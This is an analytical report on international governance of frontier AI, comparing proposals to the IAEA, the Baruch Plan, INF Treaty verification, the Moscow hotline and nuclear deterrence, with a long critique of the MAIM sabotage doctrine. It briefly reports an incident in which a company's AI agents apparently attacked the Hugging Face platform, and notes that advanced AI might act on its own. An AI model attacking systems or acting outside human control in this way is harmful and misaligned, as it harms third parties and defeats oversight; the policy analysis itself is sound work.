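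None of the Security Council's five permanent members signed. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists the United States, China, Britain and France among the absentees and notes that the call is not binding. Robinson thinks a group of medium-sized countries can still create momentum and then persuade the large ones, as has happened with some treaties. The 1997 treaty banning landmines began that way and changed the behavior of many armies, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. An AI agreement without the United States and China would cover very few frontier models.

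### The Security Council, September 23

Two days later Altman and Dario Amodei addressed the Security Council. Altman asked for international standards, quick and accurate incident reports, and secure channels for sharing them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Amodei wanted agreements against AI-assisted biological weapons, common tests for models, and better systems for evaluation and verification. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that governments could not leave public protection to technology companies, and his French counterpart called for an international framework. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026).

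The United States opposed a global regulator. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, urged each country to build up its own expertise and to limit international work to sharing good practice. "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand," he told the Council. That is a good argument for hiring experts, and the IAEA's inspectors had the advantage of well-understood physics. But the argument applies as much to national regulators as to an international one, and independent testing is one way governments could come to understand the technology.

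Writing in IPS Journal, a former OECD official uses Kratsios's remark to argue that a new body should have real technical staff. The author criticizes the session for inviting technology executives but only one speaker from outside the industry, Yoshua Bengio. The article looks outside nuclear policy for models. Governments quickly created the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering, in 1989. Under the "consensus minus one" rule of the OECD's anti-bribery convention, a country can't single-handedly block a report on its own conduct.

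These bodies address the problem the IAEA could not solve in North Korea, which was how to make a country comply. The Financial Action Task Force has no inspectors with a right of entry and no Security Council to enforce its decisions. It publishes a list of countries with poor controls against money laundering, and banks elsewhere become wary of doing business with them. An AI body could work similarly if its members refused to buy models from, or host data centers for, countries that failed its reviews. That would put substantial pressure on most countries, but less on the United States, which sells a large share of the models and chips that other countries want.

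### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have been working on something much smaller than an IAEA for AI. Shortly before Trump met Xi Jinping on September 24, an American and a Chinese scholar published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026). The proposals described in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* include no inspections, although the headline suggests them.

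Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants the United States and China to let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes explicit bans on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents. These proposals draw more on the hotline set up after the Cuban missile crisis than on the IAEA. A hotline fails if one side doesn't answer. Chinese officials refused American calls during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in February 2023, and Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University thinks Beijing may need days to decide how to respond.

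At the summit, the governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Xiao, of Tsinghua University, had recommended starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, because most people with the authority to act in a crisis lack the technical knowledge. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* warns against treating the talks as arms control that would limit either side's models. It says even an agreed set of red lines is too much to hope for in the next phase.

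China is also building its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Xiao reports that some people in Washington see it as an answer to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on chip and AI supply chains. If each power gathers its own group of countries, neither group is likely to let the other's inspectors in.

Perry World House thinks agreements on AI in nuclear systems may have better prospects than other agreements on AI. One proposal would start with such an agreement between the US and China, possibly by 2028, and later expand it into a UN-backed agency with about 70 staff, compared with around 2,500 at the IAEA. The blog RCN America DC (2025) attributes this proposal to a Dr. Robinson.

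For now, governments and companies are relying on promises. On November 9, 2026, Finland joined other governments, researchers and several large AI companies in a declaration in Paris, pledging to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings of serious incidents, according to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026).

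## The Baruch Plan and Cold War arms control as models

In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority run every plant in the world that could make material for a nuclear bomb. This proposal, the Baruch Plan, failed within months. The IAEA, created eleven years later, was a modest substitute. People who want a strict international agreement on AI still cite the Baruch Plan, some as a warning and some as a plan worth trying again. Others prefer the treaties and hotlines of the later Cold War, which required less of the two superpowers and achieved more.

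### The proposals of 1946

The American plan began with a State Department committee under Dean Acheson. Its consultants included Oppenheimer and David Lilienthal, who had run a federal electricity agency. The consultants thought inspection alone would fail because inspectors would have to judge whether each country's uranium mines and enrichment plants were meant for electricity or for bombs. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN that would own the world's uranium and do all the dangerous work. Any national enrichment plant would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

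Countries could still run power stations on fuel from the authority, which would first "denature" it so that it couldn't be used in a bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the episode for lessons about governing AI, notes that such denaturing isn't technically possible. The authority would also spread its plants across several countries, so that no single country could seize most of them if the arrangement collapsed.

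President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan at the UN, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. The Acheson–Lilienthal report had left out penalties to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history. Baruch insisted on penalties and, as Gosling recounts, wanted a simple majority to decide on them so that no country could protect itself with a veto. Five days after Baruch presented the plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a proposal that put disarmament first.

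| | Acheson–Lilienthal report, March 1946 | Baruch Plan, June 14 | Gromyko's proposal, June 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main control | International ownership of uranium and all dangerous plants | International ownership of the most dangerous plants, inspection or licensing of the rest | A ban on making, keeping or using atomic bombs |
| When the US gives up its bombs | In phases, once the authority exists | At the end, once controls work | Within three months |
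| Penalties | Not specified | Swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack | Whatever each country's own laws provide |
| Security Council veto | Not discussed | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |

At the end of December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report with Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet abstention was enough to stop the plan, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, follows the talks through two more reports. In the last, in May 1948, the commission admitted a stalemate. The talks ended in November 1949, after the first Soviet test.

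### Who would go first

Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would eliminate its bombs only when the authority could ensure that nobody else was able to build one, as the Carnegie Endowment (2005) explains. The Americans had sent most of their soldiers home and were counting on the bomb to deter a Soviet attack on Western Europe. If they disarmed within three months and the Soviet Union then built bombs in secret, they would have given up their main advantage for nothing.

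The Soviet Union worried that the United States would learn about its atomic program and then abandon the plan. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium and other atomic resources. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only "two cards", American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since the United States could have withdrawn after the survey having conceded very little.

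Negotiators usually deal with such fears by dividing an agreement into small steps. Suppose the full agreement is worth 10 points to each country, and a country that goes first loses 20 if the other backs out. Going first makes sense for a country only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to keep its word. If the two split the agreement into ten equal exchanges, the country that goes first risks only 2 points at a time, and a country that cheats early loses the remaining benefits. In 1946, though, the important concessions couldn't be split this way. The Soviet Union couldn't take back the location of a uranium mine once it had revealed it, and the United States would have remained the only nuclear power until it gave up its last bomb.

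The veto, which Baruch cared about most, probably mattered less. If a great power had started making bombs, the others could have stopped it only by threatening war, and a majority vote would not have made such a war less dangerous. Wu faults the American side for relying too heavily on a technical scheme and giving too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed.

### Would Stalin have accepted any plan?

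In August 1945, Stalin ordered a crash program to build the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians think he was unlikely to agree to any form of international control. He didn't want foreign inspectors on Soviet soil, and he seems not to have feared an arms race.

Stalin's cables with his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, which the Wilson Center has published, show a little more flexibility, at least in public. In October 1946 a Soviet scientific adviser warned that the government's position was weak because it appeared to oppose verification altogether. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that "strict international control was necessary", and in November he approved Molotov's proposal for permanent inspection bodies. But these bodies would have been part of the Security Council system, where he had a veto, and work on the Soviet bomb continued. Forty years later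 Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the Soviet bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up the American one. Gromyko's recollection is weak evidence by itself because it came so late, but it is consistent with Stalin's actions.

The Americans were not fully committed either. In Zaidi and Dafoe's account, the administration had lost hope in international control by mid-1946 and kept negotiating mainly for propaganda. Many officials expected the American nuclear monopoly to last for many years. General Groves compared American industry to an automobile and Soviet industry to an oxcart. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior government science advisers, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, and the Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima.

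Probably no plan would have worked in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe think success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or two superpowers of equal strength.

### What people conclude for AI

Zaidi and Dafoe still find something encouraging in the Baruch Plan's failure. They argue that a plan that would normally look naive can become government policy when a new technology is shocking enough and people feel that ordinary politics has broken down. This happened in 1946, when the United States officially adopted one such plan. Nobody proposed anything similar for other weapons of the time. But much of the support was shallow, and real hope lasted less than a year after Hiroshima.

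AI has not yet produced a shock comparable to Hiroshima. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". The history gives him some support. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project before the weapon was ready, but he failed to persuade them. Hiroshima made people willing to listen, but by then the United States had the bomb, and it could not agree with the Soviet Union on who should make the first concession. A shock big enough to make an AI treaty thinkable might also come from a system that only one country has.

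Benjamin Boudreaux and his colleagues at RAND draw a more pessimistic conclusion. According to Hatz's summary of their 2025 report, the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and a rival can't be expected to find a plan fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. Baruch's order of steps fits this description well. But Stalin would probably have refused a fair plan too, so the episode doesn't show that unfairness caused the plan to fail.

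The NPT also counts against the broad version of this claim, because it let five countries keep their bombs and nearly every other country accepted it. Boudreaux explains that the treaty became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed because they wanted to keep the nuclear option. Both cases fit the narrower lesson that a country that expects to catch up will refuse terms that keep it behind. China is in that position with AI, which is a problem for plans like Amodei's that combine a slowdown with tighter chip controls.

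### Trying again

Some campaigners see the failure of 1946 as a reason to try again. In *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, Guerreschi (2025) presented a group that had started work the month before. He thinks a better way of making treaties would succeed where Baruch failed, and has cited as a model the convention that wrote the US Constitution, which took effect once nine of the thirteen states had ratified it. A similar rule would get around a veto. But Baruch already had ten votes out of twelve, and they were useless without the Soviet Union. Likewise, a majority of countries could not control AI without the United States and China.

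Guerreschi also hopes to persuade people who influence Trump, including JD Vance, Elon Musk and Steve Bannon, to champion a treaty to him. Truman tried something similar when he chose Baruch, a negotiator whom conservatives trusted. The appointment made the plan more acceptable to Congress, but Baruch then made its terms harder for the Soviet Union to accept. The coalition claims in a 356-page memo that its treaty would probably prevent both superintelligence and global authoritarianism, but the record justifies far less confidence.

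The United States and China are much closer in AI than the United States and the Soviet Union were in nuclear weapons in 1946. This helps the campaigners' case, because the two countries could make more equal concessions. If both registered their chips at the same time, for example, each would learn something valuable about the other. But Zaidi and Dafoe point out that more bombs add little once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, while the strategic value of better AI has no obvious ceiling. Either country would therefore find it harder to decide that its AI was good enough.

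The most detailed treaty proposal is closer to Gromyko's ban than to Baruch's authority, but it includes the verification that Gromyko left out. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and delay superintelligence, potentially for decades. Governments would start with smaller measures and work up to the full agreement. No country would have to give up a superintelligence, since none exists yet, which avoids the worst difficulty of 1946. The superpowers made a similar promise in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, agreeing not to put nuclear weapons in orbit when neither had yet done so. But keeping warheads out of orbit required little sacrifice, while limits on training would affect one of the largest industries in the world.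 The paper describes adoption as unlikely in the near future.

*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, blames the failure of the Baruch Plan on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. It describes what countries give up in arms control as "largely symbolic", but Stalin would have disagreed, since inspectors able to find a secret bomb program would also have seen much else. ControlAI makes a stronger case when it recommends the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s, in which the superpowers limited their missile launchers and checked each other by satellite, so neither had to admit inspectors. Röhrlich notes that states chose the nuclear controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones.

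### How inspectors checked the INF Treaty

Satellite photographs can be used to count missile silos, but they don't show what is inside a factory or a sealed canister. The Soviet Union accepted thorough inspection on its own territory only under Mikhail Gorbachev, four decades after the Baruch Plan. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, he and Ronald Reagan banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. By 1991, with inspectors watching, the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

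The complete ban made the inspectors' work easier because any forbidden missile was a violation, so nobody had to keep an exact count. Missiles are also large and come from a few known factories. American inspectors lived beside the gate of a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspection and disarmament proceeded together, so neither side had to finish its part before the other began.

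The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the longer-range SS-25, and inspectors couldn't tell the two apart from the outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how this problem was solved. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so they gave off different patterns of neutrons. Experts built a detector that could measure these patterns without disrupting the missile crews' work. Inspectors could then determine whether a missile was legal without the Soviet Union having to reveal how its warheads worked.

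According to Hatz, another researcher, Hickey, concludes from this treaty that governments should make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart before they try to verify an agreement. If a treaty let companies serve customers with existing models but forbade them to train larger ones, inspectors would need a sign of training that they could measure without seeing the model. Heavy data traffic among thousands of chips used to be a fairly good sign, but it has become less reliable with reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. During this kind of training, the chips spend much of their time producing answers, just as they do when serving customers.

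### Could AI verification be made as manageable?

Mauricio Baker studied the record of nuclear verification in 2023. According to Hatz, he thinks the problems of inspecting AI projects that use thousands of specialized chips could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled successfully. His conclusion depends on two preparations. Engineers would have to develop secure and affordable ways to check what chips are doing without exposing their owners' secrets. Governments would also have to set up an incomplete inspection system early, so that they could close the gaps quickly when they wanted a stricter agreement. INF inspectors benefited from years of earlier work on detectors, and AI inspectors would need a similar head start.

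Baker and several colleagues extended the argument in 2025 by describing six largely independent ways to check large AI projects: security features inside the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that rely on people, such as protecting whistleblowers. Anyone cheating would have to defeat several methods at once. Most of the technical methods still need research, and governments would also have to trust that the devices contained no hidden means of spying.

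Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, are more doubtful. Nuclear inspectors measure physical quantities that any trained expert can check, while no test can reliably detect a harmful AI system before it does harm. Research into the inner workings of models has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept. This is a serious objection to a treaty that bans "dangerous" models, but a weaker one to a treaty that limits the computing used in training, since computing is a physical activity that inspectors could in principle measure.

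Vermeer (2024) argues in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that nuclear-style governance may suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that people can monitor. The largest training runs meet these conditions now, but cheaper training could change that. Some contributors to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* think traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI and propose new kinds of governance.

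Nuclear arms control is in poor condition. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile, which Russia denied. The treaty's inspection rights had ended in 2001, so the United States had to rely on intelligence to detect the missile. New START, which limited the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

### The Moscow hotline and the AI incident channel

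Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 has a more modest precedent in the Washington-Moscow hotline.

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, or hotline, which opened that August. It carried typed messages rather than telephone calls. Operators typed in their own language and tested the line every hour. In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbors, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft to help and used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were not joining the war.

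An AI channel could prevent the same sort of misunderstanding. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, says that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that the attack was not deliberate. Johnson knew where his planes were going, but a government may not know what a company's agents are doing. According to OpenAI's incident report, the company discovered only on July 20, a week after the attack ended, that its agents had probably attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

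VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, therefore thinks each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments could then agree on a threshold for warning each other and assign technical staff. Chan suggests covering accidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, wants both leaders to be told quickly about anything that affects nuclear command systems.

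Two later Cold War arrangements resemble this more closely than the hotline does. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of any accident or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. In 1987 they agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanently staffed offices that handled routine notices, including those required by the INF Treaty. Exchanging routine notices lets the staff confirm that the system works and get to know their counterparts before a crisis begins.

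American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations just before the September summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the new dialogue had begun. He expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, the Russian state agency Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). As of November 17, public statements had not specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to discuss AI at a summit in Shenzhen on November 18 and 19.

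Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results may already be close to the most the two countries' relations allow, VOA reported. He still thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks.

The US and Chinese armed forces are holding separate talks on crisis communication, and a new working group met in Washington on November 2 and 3. Beijing suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022 to protest Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relays a South China Morning Post report. The two sides agreed to restore the hotline in November 2023 but have rarely used it since. Washington and Moscow, by contrast, kept their hotline open through the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan.

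## Nuclear deterrence applied to AI

The United States and the Soviet Union each kept enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other while their diplomats negotiated treaties. A common explanation for why neither attacked is deterrence, preventing an act by threatening harm that outweighs its gain. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a version of it for AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). Hendrycks runs the center that published the 2023 statement on extinction, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They argue that any country that tries to dominate the world through superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, and that this expectation can stop countries from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD).

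### How mutual assured destruction works

Mutual assured destruction exists when each of two countries could suffer a full nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker. This ability to hit back, called second-strike capability, matters more than the number of warheads. If one country could destroy all of the other's missiles on the ground, it would be tempted to attack first in a crisis, and the other would be tempted to fire its missiles before losing them. From the 1960s both superpowers hid missiles in submarines, so neither could disarm the other. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary for most of that decade, thought it was enough for the surviving American weapons to be able to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry.

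Retaliation also requires knowing that an attack is happening and who launched it, and both sides have to know which acts will bring retaliation. Nuclear weapons meet these conditions fairly well. Radar and satellites can detect missiles in flight, and a nuclear strike is clearly an act that would bring retaliation. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defenses, partly so that each would remain vulnerable to retaliation.

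### The case for sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors reason roughly as follows:

1. A country that alone had superintelligence could develop new weapons fast enough to overpower its rivals, and perhaps to disable their nuclear forces. If it lost control of the AI, its rivals would be in danger too.
2. Rivals can't rely on a promise that it won't use this power, so they will treat the project as a threat to their survival.
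3. Big AI projects are easy to find and damage, because they depend on huge data centers, fragile chip supplies and companies with weak security.
4. Rivals will therefore sabotage such a project before it succeeds.
5. A government that expects this will not start one.

The paper describes this as a situation that AI powers are already in and should make more stable. Sabotage would begin with covert interference in training and could escalate to open cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on data centers, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with milder steps gives the other side a chance to back down. Governments would also tell one another which projects they won't tolerate, watch each other's progress, and build data centers away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Hendrycks's main example of an intolerable project is an "intelligence recursion",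 in which thousands of AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors.

Two other policies accompany deterrence. The first, nonproliferation, would keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by controlling advanced chips, protecting model weights and blocking misuse. The second, competitiveness, would use AI to strengthen the American economy and armed forces. Nonproliferation conflicts somewhat with deterrence, because a company that guards its weights well is harder for a rival government to watch. A defender of the strategy could answer that security that stops a criminal gang may not stop Chinese intelligence.

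The strategy rules out the Manhattan Project for AI that a congressional commission had recommended four months earlier. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a US crash program for superintelligence would invite the sabotage they describe, since it would reveal a bid for dominance and gather the necessary machines in one place. The original Manhattan Project did not face this problem, because Germany knew little about Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and had no bombers that could reach it.

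### The conditions compared

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a 2025 critique, lists seven features that made nuclear retaliation close to certain. For each one, the AI version is weaker or unproven.

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| A clear line | A nuclear strike | No obvious moment when a project becomes intolerable |
| Visibility | Radar and satellites detect missiles | Satellites can see a data center but not what its models can do |
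| Attribution | A missile's path usually shows who fired it | An attacker can disguise a cyberattack |
| A surviving second strike | Submarines and hardened silos | Unknown, though the plan is to strike before the rival has superintelligence |
| A response that works | Few missiles would fail to get through | Developers can rebuild, or move the work elsewhere |
| Control of the weapon | Warheads do nothing until someone launches them | Advanced AI might act on its own |
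| Shared understanding | Both sides knew what an attack would bring | Governments have not agreed on any such rule |

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) objects that this is the wrong test. It argues that MAIM needs neither a second strike nor attribution, because it does not rely on retaliation. A developer that expects its project to be sabotaged has a reason not to start, no matter who would sabotage it.

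Hendrycks and Khoja are right about the second strike but only half right about attribution. Anonymous sabotage may discourage a developer, but it doesn't tell the developer's government whose demands to meet. They also want early, limited attacks to communicate a rival's growing alarm, which is hard to do anonymously.

### When a rival would rather attack

A small example with made-up numbers shows what the threat depends on. Suppose China is watching a large American project. It would lose 100 points if the project led to American dominance. Sabotage would cost China 30 points, mostly through American retaliation, and would have a 60 percent chance of stopping a dangerous project. If *p* is the probability that the project is dangerous, China's expected losses are:

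- Waiting: 100*p*
- Sabotage: 30 + 40*p*

The 40*p* term is the expected loss from cases in which the sabotage fails. Sabotage is the better choice when *p* is above 50 percent. If a covert cyberattack were as likely to work but carried a loss of only 10 points, it would be worthwhile when *p* is above about 17 percent. But if the 30-point attack had only a 30 percent chance of working, it would never be worthwhile, so the threat to carry it out would not be credible.

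China can't observe *p* directly. Suppose its initial estimate is 20 percent, and its spies then report that the project is close to success. If they report this about 90 percent of dangerous projects and 10 percent of harmless ones, the estimate rises to 69 percent and China attacks. About three in ten such attacks would hit a harmless project. If the spies are less reliable, and report this about 70 percent of dangerous projects and 30 percent of harmless ones, the estimate rises only to 37 percent, and China waits even if the project is dangerous.

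Poor intelligence can therefore weaken the threat, but it can also provoke an attack if China is already frightened. If China thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the project is dangerous, its expected loss from attacking at once is 54 points. If it could learn the truth in a month and still have time to act, it would attack only a dangerous project, and its expected loss would fall to 42. But a dangerous project might succeed during that month, and if the chance of that is above two-thirds, China does better to attack immediately.

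An attack like that would also undermine deterrence. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a threat to shoot anyone who takes another step works only if they believe stopping will keep them safe. If China attacks harmless and dangerous projects alike, the United States does not protect itself by choosing harmless ones.

### Can a rival see the line?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) treats both kinds of mistake as the central weakness of MAIM. In it, Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centers are visible but reveal only part of a country's progress, because better algorithms matter too. DeepSeek's R1 apparently surprised American officials because they had missed such advances. The work is also spread across many laboratories, and spies who measure a rival's progress can also steal its methods.

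Deterrence depends heavily on how long an intelligence recursion would take. David Abecassis, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warns in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that it might run too quickly for anyone to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections range from months to years. Nobody has observed a complete recursion, so neither side can prove its case.

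Hendrycks and Khoja add that deterrence can work with a vague line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how devastating it would have to be. This is a good reply to demands for a precise threshold, but a recursion would be harder to notice than a power grid failure because it would take place inside a company's computers. If Amodei is right that AI has begun to speed up its own development, companies are approaching the line in small steps, none of which is an obvious reason for an attack.

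Hendrycks and his co-authors think the threat of sabotage would persuade governments to accept inspections, which would make it easier to see when a country crosses the line. Abecassis finds this circular, because a government needs to know what its rival is doing before it can credibly threaten punishment. He would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Inspectors could monitor both, but a line there would also stop much of the useful AI.

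### Can sabotage stop a project?

Abecassis doubts that threatening to sabotage AI projects can deter governments from pursuing them. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to a saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has taken part in, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both countries but stopped neither. A delay may not deter a government that believes it is competing for its survival. The attacker would therefore have to threaten something more valuable than the project, which brings the two countries closer to war.

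Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (RAND, 2025) that a country threatened with sabotage might as well continue its AI program, since giving it up would also mean losing it. This objection overlooks the benefits of stopping. The country would save money and avoid escalation, and its rival might stop too.

In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja claim less for MAIM than the original paper seemed to. They say it would be useful even against a determined racer, who would have to spend heavily on protection and would reveal hostile intentions by refusing to negotiate. That may well slow a project, but it is a much weaker achievement than preventing nuclear war altogether, which is what supporters of mutual assured destruction credit it with.

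### Would the arrangement be stable?

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay from early 2026, Mazarr repeats his warning of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He thinks neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. He also expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, and in some fields long before others, so no single moment would justify the risk of war.

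RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* partly supports Hendrycks and colleagues. In its simplest model, a prisoner's dilemma that the United States and China play once, both countries sabotage each other, even though both would have more economic growth if they cooperated. The model supports their claim that rivals have reasons to attack, but it offers no evidence that this keeps the peace.

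Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They argue that governments will spy on each other's projects and prepare cyberattacks whether or not the practice has a name, so agreed warnings and limits are better than none. This is their strongest argument, and it supports hotlines, inspections and talks about red lines. It gives less support to keeping data centers vulnerable, because that makes it easier for a government that has misread the evidence to attack.

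Protecting AI projects also has dangers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if developers learned to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left as a deterrent.

### Attack before completion

Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM it threatens to attack before a rival finishes building its AI system. Mazarr writes that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD", in which neither side could gain by striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the distinction. They call the parallel with MAD "pedagogical" and say the better comparison is with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program by force.

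That comparison is more accurate but less reassuring. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. Neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and neither did Iran when it was bombed in 2025. Many historians think the 1981 raid led Iraq to expand the secret enrichment work that inspectors later missed. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites, but Lyndon Johnson's administration decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

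The early Cold War also complicates the claim that a superpower will not accept a large disadvantage. When the American atomic monopoly ended after four years, the Soviet Union had tested only one bomb, and it needed more than a decade to build a force that could reliably destroy the United States. *A Cold War Model for AI* (Hendrycks and Schmidt, 2025) is therefore wrong to say that the Soviet Union had reached parity by then. The Soviet Union had no means of attacking the American weapons plants, so its restraint is weak evidence of how a country that could attack would behave. Still, it responded to a dangerous lead by spying and building, which China could also do.

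The nuclear comparison makes it easy to grasp the strange idea that two rivals may be safer if each can hurt the other. It also brings decades of thinking about signals, misunderstandings and gradual escalation. Hatz argues that nuclear concepts can be useful for analyzing AI even where the two technologies differ. But the name also lends MAIM the reputation of a doctrine that many people believe kept the peace for decades. The Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* calls such acronyms "undeniably effective" at attracting attention. If the MAIM paper had instead proposed "preventive attacks on data centers", readers would have thought first of Iraq and Iran.

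The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, has urged policymakers to "put this strategy into action". In early 2026 Mazarr thought that neither Washington nor Beijing saw the competition this way. American officials assumed they would stay ahead, and Chinese experts expected a gradual contest over adoption. The US–China talks that autumn concerned warnings about accidents, and their published results included no threshold beyond which sabotage would be justified. Either government could be secretly preparing such attacks, but they can't deter the other government if it doesn't know about them.

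### A silo or a city

Other analysts use the nuclear precedent to recommend the opposite policy. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States to disperse and protect its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also argues for resilience, citing the developments that stabilized the superpower rivalry. Baum and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, suggest threatening retaliation against anyone who attacks vital AI infrastructure, which is much closer to the original nuclear doctrine.

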